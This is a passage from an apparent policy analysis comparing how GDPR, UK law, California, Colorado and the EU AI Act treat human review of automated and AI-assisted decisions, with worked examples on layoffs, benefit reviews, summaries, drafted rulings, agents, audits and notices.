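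In Colorado, unlike in the UK, the act still covers a decision that a person has diligently reviewed. Someone who suffers an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review" afterwards, by a trained person who considers the primary evidence, has authority to change the decision and doesn't default to the system's output. The deployer has to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may greatly limit the duty for a company that rejects thousands of applicants.

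The EU AI Act uses almost the same words for an exception. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier decides whether the exception applies and must document that decision.

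But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however little influence it has. A tool that converts application forms into a standard layout could use the exception, while one that scores the applicants could not. This makes the AI Act the widest of the six tests for the systems on its list, because a scoring tool remains covered no matter how much humans are involved.

### Forty names in twelve minutes

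A hypothetical company with 400 employees wants to cut jobs. It buys a tool that predicts each employee's future performance from sales and attendance records, and the tool lists 40 people for dismissal. A manager spends 12 minutes reviewing the list, an average of 18 seconds per name. She removes two people whose work she knows well and confirms the other 38.

The table shows how each test would probably apply if all six laws were in force and covered the company. The last column changes one fact: the manager spends two days reading the 40 files and talking to supervisors before confirming the same 38 names.

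| Test | Twelve minutes | Two days |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| UK, "no meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
| California privacy rules, "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered |
| California SB 947, "primarily relies" | Covered, and the company broke the law | Possibly covered, but lawful if the company gives notice |
| Colorado, "materially influence" | Covered | Covered |
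| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Covered, no exception | Covered, no exception |

The British regulator expects meaningful involvement in the decision about each person. The company would cite the two names that the manager removed as proof that she was in control. Those removals show that she had authority and used it when she knew something the tool didn't, but not that she considered the other 38 people, who lost their jobs.

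The GDPR result is less certain because the regulation has no definition like the British one. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the dismissed employees could also argue that the list played a determining role, since the manager followed it in 95% of cases, and that producing it was already the decision. This argument is weaker in the two-day version because the manager checked the names against independent evidence, even though the rate of agreement is the same.

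The 12-minute version violates SB 947 either way. If the manager added nothing, the company relied solely on the tool, which the law forbids. If reading the list counts as a contribution, the company relied primarily on the tool and failed to have anyone corroborate its output. If each dismissal counted as one violation, the basic penalty would be 38 × $500, or $19,000, which might not do much to deter a company that is saving 38 salaries.

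Even in the two-day version, nobody opens the other 360 files. Somebody with a worse record than several people on the list keeps their job because the tool didn't pick them. The manager's careful work protects people on the list from wrongful dismissal, but the tool determined who was at risk.

### Choosing whom to investigate

The same issue arises when a model selects people for investigation. DWP, the UK's benefits department, is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to examine in its Targeted Case Review programme. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* reports the department's assurance that staff will always decide the cases the model selects. The article credits the review programme as a whole, not the model, with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments.

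The department's position is reasonable if the only decision that matters is whether to change someone's benefit. The facts also differ from those in the SCHUFA case, whose reasoning British courts may consider but don't have to follow. In that case, a low credit score almost always led to a refusal, whereas only 21% of case reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial. That figure covers reviews in general, so the rate for cases the model selects may be higher or lower. But if staff find nothing wrong in most reviews, being selected doesn't determine the result.

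Selection can change who loses money even if every employee decides correctly. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 10% of the claims in each group contain an overpayment. A skewed model selects 300 people from the first group and 100 from the second, and does no better than chance within each group. Staff then correctly find 30 overpayments in the first group and 10 in the second, so people in the first group have to repay three times as often, even though both groups were equally likely to have been overpaid. The Administrative Fairness Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

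A review is also a burden. At the 21% rate, staff find no error for 79 of every 100 people reviewed. A review could count as a significant effect under UK law, depending on what claimants have to do. A quick check of records the department already holds probably wouldn't qualify. A review would be much more likely to qualify if claimants had to produce months of bank statements and lost their payments for missing the deadline. Claimants may struggle to argue that the selection was unfair, because the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to stop people from evading it.

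Colorado's wording suits selection better, since choosing whose claim the staff will examine constrains the decisions they can make. But an American agency or contractor could argue that its model was for fraud prevention, which the act exempts.

### The cheapest reviewer

The narrow tests give an organisation a reason to add a reviewer who does little. For 10,000 job applications, a recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each needs about 56 hours, while one who spends ten minutes needs about 1,667. If both satisfied the law, an employer could choose the quicker review, save more than 1,600 hours and still avoid the duties that come with solely automated decisions.

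Whether the employer can avoid the rules this way depends on the evidence. Software can record how long a reviewer had a file open and whether they looked at anything besides the score. The employers in the ICO findings couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores. A rejected applicant has to prove how carefully the reviewer read the file unless a rule puts the burden of proof on the deployer, as SB 947 does. Under such a rule, these gaps in the record would count against the deployer.

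Wide tests leave deployers little to gain from appointing a reviewer in name only, because the rules apply either way. They can also remove a reason to pay for a good reviewer. In the invented company, two days of real checking would free the employer from the British rules but change almost nothing about its duties in Colorado. A legislature could correct this by reducing some duties for deployers that can prove they review every case properly, but enforcing that would require distinguishing proper review from nominal review, the same problem that makes narrow tests hard to enforce.

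The usual objection to wide tests is that they cover harmless tools. For example, a manager may use software to calculate each employee's length of service before deciding whom to promote. The figure affects the result, but it is a simple fact that anyone can check. If the law required a notice for every tool like this, applicants would receive so many that they would stop reading them, including the one about a score that led to their rejection. If an employer had 50 tools that affected decisions about staff, each needing 20 hours of paperwork, and only five could do serious harm, it would spend 900 of its 1,000 hours on the other 45.

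Raising the threshold also exempts systems from the rules that may be harmful. When US federal agencies switched to the narrower "principal basis" test, some law-enforcement uses lost their high-risk status. A system can make a large difference without being the main reason for a decision. For example, a manager choosing between two equally good candidates may give a score little weight, but the score still determines who gets the job if it breaks the tie.

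SB 947 avoids part of this difficulty by varying an employer's duties with the system's influence. It bans some uses however little the employer relies on the system, requires corroboration and notice for primary reliance, and forbids sole reliance. An employer that uses a score as a minor factor has little extra to do. The same approach could work with a wider test that requires a short notice for any material influence and adds more demanding duties as the influence grows. Regulators would still need to find out how much influence a system had, which is difficult if the only record is a manager's signature.

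## Do AI summaries, drafts and agents count as influence?

Legislators mostly had scores and recommendations in mind when they wrote the tests of influence. An investigator can compare a score with the threshold and count how often officials followed it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, and much of what they do in an office looks like clerical work. A model can summarise a claimant's file or draft a letter refusing the claim. It can also run an agent, which is software that carries out a series of steps by itself, such as looking up records and sending messages. Any of these can change the result without anyone seeing a recommendation.

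### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a benefits office stops Dana's benefit because she missed an appointment, and she appeals. Her file is 80 pages long, and page 61 is a letter showing that she was in hospital that day. A language model summarizes the file in half a page. The summary mentions the missed appointment, two reminders and an earlier absence, all accurately, but leaves out the hospital letter. The official reads the summary and rejects the appeal.

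An office can count how often its staff depart from a score, but its records don't show when they depart from a summary. Checking a summary requires reading the file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Suppose 1,000 appeals a year each depend on one document, and the summary omits that document in 4% of them. If officials happen to open the full file in a quarter of those 40 cases, ten people win appeals they would otherwise have lost. The other 30 lose, and their refusals look the same in the records as correct ones.

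Baum and Laux also distinguish reviewers who form their own judgment from reviewers whose judgment is partly based on how the system represents the case. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to explain that oversight is hard because assessing a system requires some independence from it, and relying on its representations reduces that independence. An official who knows Dana only from the summary has very little independence left.

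The UK's Home Office has tried an AI tool that summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews for caseworkers, who still decided the claims. The department's evaluation, published in April 2025, found that the tool saved about 23 minutes a case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary doesn't know where in the transcript to check it. The time saved doesn't measure whether the summaries changed any decisions.

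Summaries can also be consistently slanted. In 2025 Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took case notes on 617 people receiving adult social care from a London council, swapped the gender in each record, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, so a woman's needs could look milder than a man's when their notes were otherwise identical. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models are now old, but the difference between them suggests that an agency should test the model it plans to use. Rickman did not measure whether the wording affected care workers' decisions.

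Another 2025 experiment, by Abeer Alessa and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, did measure readers' choices, though only about shopping. About 70 people read either a product review or a language model's summary of one. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading the original. Officials, unlike shoppers, have a duty to be fair and a file to consult, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them. But the experiment does show that a summary can change readers' choices without recommending anything.

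A more direct test would use closed cases with known merits. Researchers would randomly give officials the full file, a complete summary, or a summary missing one decisive document, and compare the refusal rates. If officials refused 20% of appeals with the complete summary and 35% with the incomplete one, the 15-point gap would measure the effect of the omission. Researchers could also record reading time, since an official who opens the file may catch the omission.

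### Who wrote the ruling?

A draft goes further than a summary because it usually includes a proposed decision. In 2024 Nevada's employment department signed a contract with Google for a system that reads the transcript of an unemployment appeal hearing and drafts the ruling. A human referee is supposed to check the draft, edit it and issue the decision. The department hoped to cut the writing time from hours to minutes.

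Such a system saves more time when people check its work less carefully. If writing a ruling takes three hours and checking every finding in a draft against the transcript takes two, a careful referee saves one hour, while one who skims the draft for five minutes saves nearly three. An agency that counts rulings per week will think the referee who skims is doing better.

People are also more tempted to skim good prose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a text was accurate. A mistake in a ruling can be hard to correct later, because courts hearing a further appeal often accept the first tribunal's findings of fact. If the referee signs a draft that wrongly states that the claimant admitted to leaving her job voluntarily, a judge may never reopen the question.

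As with risk scores, the obvious remedy is for the person to decide first. The referee could record the result and the main reasons before the model turns them into a ruling, so the draft could no longer determine the result. This change might also bring the system within the EU AI Act's exception for improving finished work. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such an improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal position.

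### Would a selective summary escape in Colorado?

The Colorado General Assembly wrote two different exemptions for this sort of work. One excludes a tool from the act's definition of automated decision-making technology if an individual uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The other excludes an action from the definition of a consequential decision if the system only summarises, organises or presents information and produces no score, ranking, recommendation "or other inference that materially influences an outcome".

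Dana's office would rely on the first exemption, because it has no condition about influence. If the tool only summarises, the act doesn't cover it, however much the summary affects her appeal. Dana could reply that deciding which facts matter is a judgment about her case, so the tool wasn't "solely" summarising. But every summary involves that choice, so if a court accepted her argument, the exemption would cover almost nothing.

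Her better argument is that the legislature must have had a reason to attach a condition to the second exemption. If the first already excuses all summaries, the condition seems pointless, and courts try to avoid reading a statute that way. The office could answer that the second exemption would still protect a product that scores some claimants and summarises the files of others, since such a product doesn't solely summarise. Both readings are plausible. The first exemption also covers only tools used for "human review of administrative processing", an awkward phrase that might limit it to jobs such as checking whether a form is complete.

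So a selective summary could well escape oversight. The office would have a much weaker case if the model had added that Dana gave no good reason for her absence, because that is an inference. But leaving out the letter does the same damage whether or not the model adds that inference. A vendor might therefore avoid oversight by deleting the recommendation at the end of its summaries while keeping the selection of facts that pointed to it.

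Drafts are less likely to be exempt. Only the first exemption mentions drafting, and a letter refusing a claim contains more than information for review. The act counts recommending a result as one way of materially influencing a decision, and an unsigned refusal is hard to read as anything but a recommendation. The office could much more easily argue that a draft letter asking Dana for a missing bank statement is exempt.

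### A chatbot that forbids it

Many officials don't need a special tool, because they can paste a file into a general chatbot. Colorado's act exempts systems that communicate with consumers in ordinary language. The exemption applies only if nobody has contracted, advertised, configured or intended the system for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in one.

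If Dana's office sets up a chatbot to assess appeals, it has configured the system for a consequential decision and loses the exemption, even if the vendor's policy bans that use. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a caseworker does this privately, against the rules. The caseworker intended the use, which seems to break the first condition, but the office may not know about it and so can't send the notices that the act requires. The vendor is fairly safe in both situations, because its duty to give deployers documentation applies only if someone marketed, configured, contracted or licensed the product for such decisions.

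The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that European organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since people can use them for almost anything. Under the European Commission's draft, such a tool is high-risk if its supplier promotes it as useful for everything without consistently excluding the listed uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

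The EU and Colorado are closer on this than they first appear, because both look beyond a supplier's usage policy to how it markets the system. The EU's rules are clearer about a customer who ignores a ban in that policy. An organisation that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations, which are heavier than a user's. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm note of 20 November, adds that the amended act specifies what information, technical access and help the original supplier must then give. A council that builds its own benefits assistant on a commercial chatbot could take on these obligations without having written any software.

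### Adding up the parts

The Commission published its draft in May 2026 and closed the consultation in July. It had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500, so the details may still change.

One example in the draft is a system that scans documents in visa files, converts them to text, sorts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates. The European Commission would exempt it from the high-risk rules as a narrow procedural task, provided it doesn't rank or hide documents, label them "useful" or "less useful", suggest next steps or assess anyone's credibility. By that reasoning, Dana's summary may not qualify, because leaving her letter off the only page the official reads comes close to hiding it.

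The draft also allows an exception for preparatory work. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance can qualify, because it supplies general information and evaluates nobody, but a tool that recommends a result or evaluates the particular case can't. A summary of Dana's file is harder to classify, since it is about her case but doesn't openly evaluate her. The Commission wants its exceptions read narrowly and treats any impact on the substance of a decision as material, so a summary that selects facts for a benefits decision probably wouldn't qualify. If it also assesses her health or reliability, it may count as profiling, which rules out every exception.

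The table shows how the main functions would probably be treated. The last column assumes a use on the AI Act's high-risk list, such as deciding eligibility for an essential benefit.

| What the system does | Colorado's act | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a file and sorts it into fixed folders | Exempt | Can be exempt |
| Lists the relevant legal provisions | Exempt | Can be exempt |
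| Summarises the file and selects the facts | Possibly exempt | Probably covered |
| Drafts a refusal for signature | Probably covered | Covered |
| Does all of this as a linked chain | Covered if the output affects the result | Covered as one system |

The draft has a specific rule for the last row. If several AI systems jointly have a material influence on an individual decision, the Commission would treat them as a single system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The draft expressly applies this rule to agents that coordinate linked actions. The aim is to stop a supplier from splitting one high-risk product into several modules that look harmless.

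The rule may cover too much. A part stays exempt only if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't feed an output that materially influences the case. But an ordinary document scanner feeds everything that comes after it. If it misreads the date on Dana's hospital letter, the summary and the ruling will repeat the mistake. The scanner's manufacturer can hardly know every chain a customer might use it in, so in practice much will depend on who assembled the chain and for what purpose.

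### Six small steps

Suppose the office handling Dana's claim uses an agent to review claims. The agent detects a change in her records, opens a review, chooses which documents to request, and writes to her. She has moved, and the letter goes to her old address. The agent then sets a deadline, records that she hasn't replied, and prepares a suspension of her payments.

None of the first five steps looks like a decision about Dana's income, but together they caused her to lose her benefit. In Colorado, a deployer could describe most of them as administrative routing, routine scheduling or workflow management, which the act exempts when they don't materially influence a covered decision. Colorado's definitions contain no express rule for assessing the steps together, although a court could reach the Commission's result by treating the whole agent as the technology that influenced the decision.

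Small error rates also accumulate. If each of the six steps goes right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, about 89% of cases (0.98⁶) will contain no mistakes, and roughly one in nine will contain at least one. Some of these mistakes will be harmless and a later step may correct others, but a mistake can also cause further errors, as when the wrong address led to a failure to reply.

### Approving everything

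The office could require a caseworker to approve each step. With 60 cases a day and six steps per case, the caseworker would have 360 approvals to make, which would take two hours at 20 seconds each or six hours at a minute each. If 2% of steps are wrong, the caseworker should refuse about seven and approve the other 353, and approving that many could make clicking "yes" a habit.

Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The volume of material is part of the problem, but to judge one step properly, the caseworker also has to remember what the agent did earlier and foresee what it will do next. The letter to Dana looks fine unless the caseworker remembers that the review began because Dana's records had changed. People cope by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced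 programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan.

The paper also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. The damage may go further if developers train later agents on people's approvals, because a careless approval then teaches the agent that the step was right. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers, so it doesn't show how quickly a benefits caseworker would tire. But the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to programming.

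One alternative is to review finished cases in batches. If a fault affects 2% of cases, a reviewer who looks at a random sample of 100 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one of them, but still has to recognise the fault. Comparing cases helps. A wrong address in Dana's file may look like bad luck until the reviewer sees that 30 of 40 suspended claimants have recently moved, which makes it look like a fault. If the office holds suspensions until the end of the week and reviews them together, the reviewer can stop wrong ones before anybody loses money.

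Batch review is also tedious. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but changes to the interface didn't resolve their doubts about their feedback. Eight tutors on a statistics course are a small group, and nobody's income was at stake, but they found even a light load of five conversations a week repetitive.

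Limiting what the agent may do cuts the number of approvals. The office could let it request documents and prepare files, but not stop a payment. If one case in 20 reaches the point where a payment might be stopped, the caseworker has three approvals a day instead of 360 and can spend 20 minutes on each. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, sets a similar limit in a pilot that began in six states in January 2026. Companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, but only a licensed clinician may decide against payment. However, the companies earn a share of the money saved, so the clinicians who check the software work for firms that profit from refusals.

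Automated checks can deal with some mistakes before a person sees the case. Simple software could compare the address on each letter with the latest record, block a suspension if earlier post was returned, or reject a summary unless it lists every document it left out. That list would have shown "hospital letter, page 61" to the official who read Dana's appeal. These checks work equally well on the first case and the thousandth, but they find only the faults that somebody anticipated. A second language model could look for the rest, although models often make the same mistakes as each other. If the second model also rated the hospital letter as unimportant, it would pass the summary.

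## What forms can scrutiny take, and do they work?

An office can compare addresses and sample its own closed cases, but it alone then decides how thoroughly to check. Most legal scrutiny involves someone else, such as a regulator, an auditor, a judge or the claimant. Before launch, an organisation may have to justify a system, assess its impact, test it and list it in a public register. Once the system is running, the people it affects may get a notice, an explanation and a human review. If those fail, an outside auditor or a court may examine the system or its decisions. Few laws require more than three or four of these measures, and each measure misses some kinds of error.

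### Having to make the case first

Green proposes a two-stage review before a government agency adopts a high-stakes system. The agency would first write a report that justifies using the system at all and gives evidence that the planned human oversight works. It would then publish the report and could use the system only if the public or an elected body approved.

The report must show that it is appropriate to use an algorithm in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, and mentions that critics object to facial recognition and predictive policing however accurate they become. For other uses, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, predicts an outcome that can be validly measured, and is open to inspection. The agency needs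 stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly the algorithm decides | Mainly people decide, using the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

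Choosing which claimants to check requires fairly little discretion, so a well-tested fraud model could do most of it. The office handling Dana's claim would struggle to show that its model meets that standard, because the model was trained on caseworkers' refusals and nobody knows how many of those were correct.

Green would require more than an accurate algorithm when people will work with it. Developers would run experiments first with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system, to see whether they make better decisions with it. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the officials afterwards, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

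The amount of evidence this takes depends on how good the reviewers are. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier example changed 340 decisions in every 10,000, and 44% of the changes were right. To distinguish 44% from 50% (at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), researchers would need about 560 changed decisions, or roughly 16,500 old cases. A reviewer who corrected 60% of the errors and overturned 1% of the correct results would be right in 76% of changes, and about 700 cases would be enough to distinguish that from 50%. An agency with very good reviewers can therefore show that they help with a fairly small sample, and if the result is still unclear after 700 cases, the review probably isn't helping much.

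Green bases the approval stage on existing procedures. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do when they write regulations.

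Requiring an agency to publish its justification and get an elected council's approval before launch might well have stopped Robodebt, since outside lawyers could have compared the justification with the statute. Review before launch is weaker against faults that appear later, when the claimants change or a supplier updates the model. A council can also approve a bad system, or reject a good one because of a scandal elsewhere, and officials go on making their own mistakes during the review. In 2022, Green found no policy that required anyone to test human oversight before launch.

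### When staff keep having to correct it

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, says that a system's design is deficient if the system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. It says institutions should not put such a system into production until they have properly mitigated the risks.

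The EDPS doesn't define "frequent". In Dana's fraud queue, a good caseworker approves three flagged claims in four. That doesn't mean the system has malfunctioned, because the queue exists to choose claims for checking, but it could count as a malfunction if the rule is taken literally. The rule makes more sense for output that staff are supposed to accept most of the time, such as draft rulings. If referees have to rewrite a third of the drafts, they are probably missing errors in some of the others.

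Most of the checklist concerns the people who oversee the system. It recommends that institutions cap each operator's workload, let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, have more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, and periodically test how staff decide without the system. It also suggests planting known errors among the real cases, provided this affects no individual, and recording how many the operators catch.

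An office can plant errors to measure how often staff overturn wrong recommendations and how often they overturn correct ones, which its override rate doesn't separate. Suppose it mixes 100 wrong recommendations and 400 correct ones into a month's work, and staff correct 40 of the wrong ones (40%) and overturn 8 of the correct ones (2%). They are 20 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one, so their review reduces errors whenever the system is wrong more than about 4.8% of the time (one in 21).

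The EDPS presents the checklist as an aid to reflection, not a formal test of compliance. It can help an institution that wants to find its weaknesses, but an institution can also tick every box without doing any of the work.

### 303 tools and 18 assessments

An impact assessment makes officials write down what a system is for, what data it uses and whom it could hurt. At best, it catches problems that nobody had been asked to consider, such as a missing right of appeal. The organisation that wants the system usually fills in the form, so the assessment rarely catches problems that its staff don't know about or would rather not record. Green adds that the assessments in existing policies mostly cover accuracy and fairness, and that they leave out whether the decision suits an algorithm and whether people can oversee it.

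Canada has the longest record of publishing such assessments. In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, released a register of government automation she had assembled from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. It listed 303 tools, about 95% of them federal. The federal government had published 18 assessments at the time.

The difference doesn't measure violations, because the directive doesn't apply to systems launched before April 2020 and Redden's list includes pilots and tools that make no decisions about anyone. Even so, a citizen who relied on the official assessments would have had a very incomplete idea of what the government was using. The government has tightened the rules several times after its own reviews. In 2023, for example, it extended the directive to decisions about its own employees and required departments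 to publish expert peer reviews, or summaries of them, before launching a system. These changes should improve the assessments that departments complete, but they don't address systems that departments never assess.

A public register has a similar weakness, because it lists a system only if somebody enters it. It works well as a way for journalists, researchers and lawyers to learn that a system exists, so they can ask about it. Dana would learn from a register that her office scores requests for advances, but not that a score had delayed hers.

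### Testing on old cases

Testing a system on cases with known outcomes can reveal poor accuracy, scores that are far from the actual probabilities, and large differences between groups. It does not reveal a badly chosen target, as in the hospital software that predicted cost, and it provides little information about people whose outcomes nobody recorded because an official refused or jailed them.

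Testing is also difficult when a group is small. Suppose an employer tests a screening tool on its last 1,000 applicants, of whom 15 said they were disabled. The tool passes 3 of the 15, or 20%, and 40% of the other applicants. With so few people, the tool's real pass rate for disabled applicants could plausibly be from about 4% to 48%, so the employer can't tell whether there is a serious problem or none. A developer could find out by pooling data from 50 employers.

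An act of the Colorado General Assembly requires developers to give deployers a description of a product's known limitations and risks, along with instructions for monitoring it. The act doesn't require developers to test for limitations or risks, so a developer that has never checked how its product treats disabled applicants has no known limitation to report on that point.

### What Colorado's notices tell people

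Colorado's 2026 act relies mainly on scrutiny after a system launches. Before using a covered system, a deployer must tell people that the system will materially influence a decision about them. A prominent public notice near the point of contact, such as a link on a rental application, is enough.

After an adverse outcome, the person gets an individual disclosure within 30 days. It must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and give a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

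A landlord rejects a rental application from Maria, a hypothetical tenant. The disclosure notice leads her to ask for more information, and she learns that a screening product ranked her using credit files and court records. She has never been to court. The court record belongs to someone with the same name, and she can have the error corrected. Without the notice, she would probably have assumed that her income was the reason for the rejection.

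If the records were right but the product put far too much weight on an old debt, Maria could do much less, because the right of correction doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores. The state's August draft of the detailed rules would have required deployers to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, but the October draft dropped this as a separate requirement, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). Federal credit law already requires American lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. But even a full list of reasons wouldn't show Maria that the product also ranked thousands of other people too low.

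### Colorado's reviewer

Someone in Maria's position may also ask for "meaningful human review". The Colorado General Assembly defines this as review by an individual whom the deployer designates and who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
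- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations and categories of input; and
- have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, though the developer can keep source code, model weights and other trade secrets to itself.

The definition describes a capable reviewer well. Its most important requirement is that reviewers look at primary evidence, because people who see only a model's inputs rarely improve on its output. The ban on defaulting to the output is much harder to enforce, since a reviewer who agrees with the system after careful thought writes the same answer as one who doesn't think at all. Under this definition, a deployer can also designate the person who made the original decision as the reviewer, and it doesn't have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

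The deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the rules Colorado adopted in November, the relevant factors include the potential harm, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A company that declines to offer a review on these grounds must justify its decision with specific evidence.

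That burden should make the exception fairly narrow for large companies. If a lender refuses 20,000 applicants a year, 5% ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews would take 500 hours and cost $25,000 at $50 an hour. The lender would struggle to show that this was unreasonable. If every applicant asked, the reviews would cost $500,000, and the lender would have a stronger case. The October draft also presumed review to be reasonable when a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need, unless the deployer could show, for example, that review couldn't change the outcome.

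Time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. The October draft gave deployers 45 days to complete a review. If Maria's landlord took the full 30 days it was allowed to send the disclosure, and she asked for a review the same day, she could wait until day 75 for an answer. By then, someone else would be living in the flat. Review on request also reaches only the people who ask, so it is a poor way to find an error that affects everyone.

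Dana would probably have no right to this review in Colorado. According to Mondaq, the state's Department of Law said in a cover letter to the October draft that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments, although it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. Under that interpretation, a state agency that stopped her benefit would still have to follow other laws, but it wouldn't owe her the act's notices or reviews.

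### New York's bias audits

New York City has tried outside audits. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

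The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio,

impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the group selected most often)

If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the New York law sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it could face a discrimination claim under other laws.

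The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. It also doesn't check whether the tool can identify good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would do very well on the audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1.

Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence hiring enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing report could mean either that the law doesn't apply or that the employer is ignoring it.

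The city did little to find out which it was. New York's State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received two complaints in two years. When the auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it looked at, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

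Complaints were likely to be rare because so few employers posted a notice. Employers may also have had a reason not to publish an audit, since an unfavourable one could help a rejected applicant sue, while the penalty under Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation. The New York evidence is strong evidence against letting employers decide whether they need an audit. It is weaker evidence against audits in general, because a regulator that could demand a list of every employer's tools would have known which employers to investigate.

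### When any deposit counts as income

Courts can strike down a rule for everyone at once, which the other instruments mostly can't do. South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. From April 2022, people could apply only online. An automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income, and in many cases the regulations treated its decision as final.

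In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that one test was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit. A woman whose neighbour paid R500 into her account for safekeeping, or who had borrowed it for a week, could appear to have an income. Appeals were also online-only. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but the bank checks don't explain all of the fall because the government also lowered the income limit that year.

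The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. Like Robodebt's averaging, the deposit test was a fixed rule, so judges could see what was wrong with it without statistics.

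The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026, more than four years after the regulations took effect. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the January 2025 win did not by itself get anyone paid. Organisations brought the case for the applicants, and people refused a grant of US$23 a month could hardly have paid for it themselves.

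Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's 2026 act, so a person refused a flat or a job cannot sue under it. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the Colorado General Assembly now requires courts in those cases to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame. Contract clauses that shift one company's own liability to the other are generally void. These changes are useful because they make it harder for a vendor to leave its customer to pay all the damages.

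### The act that never took effect

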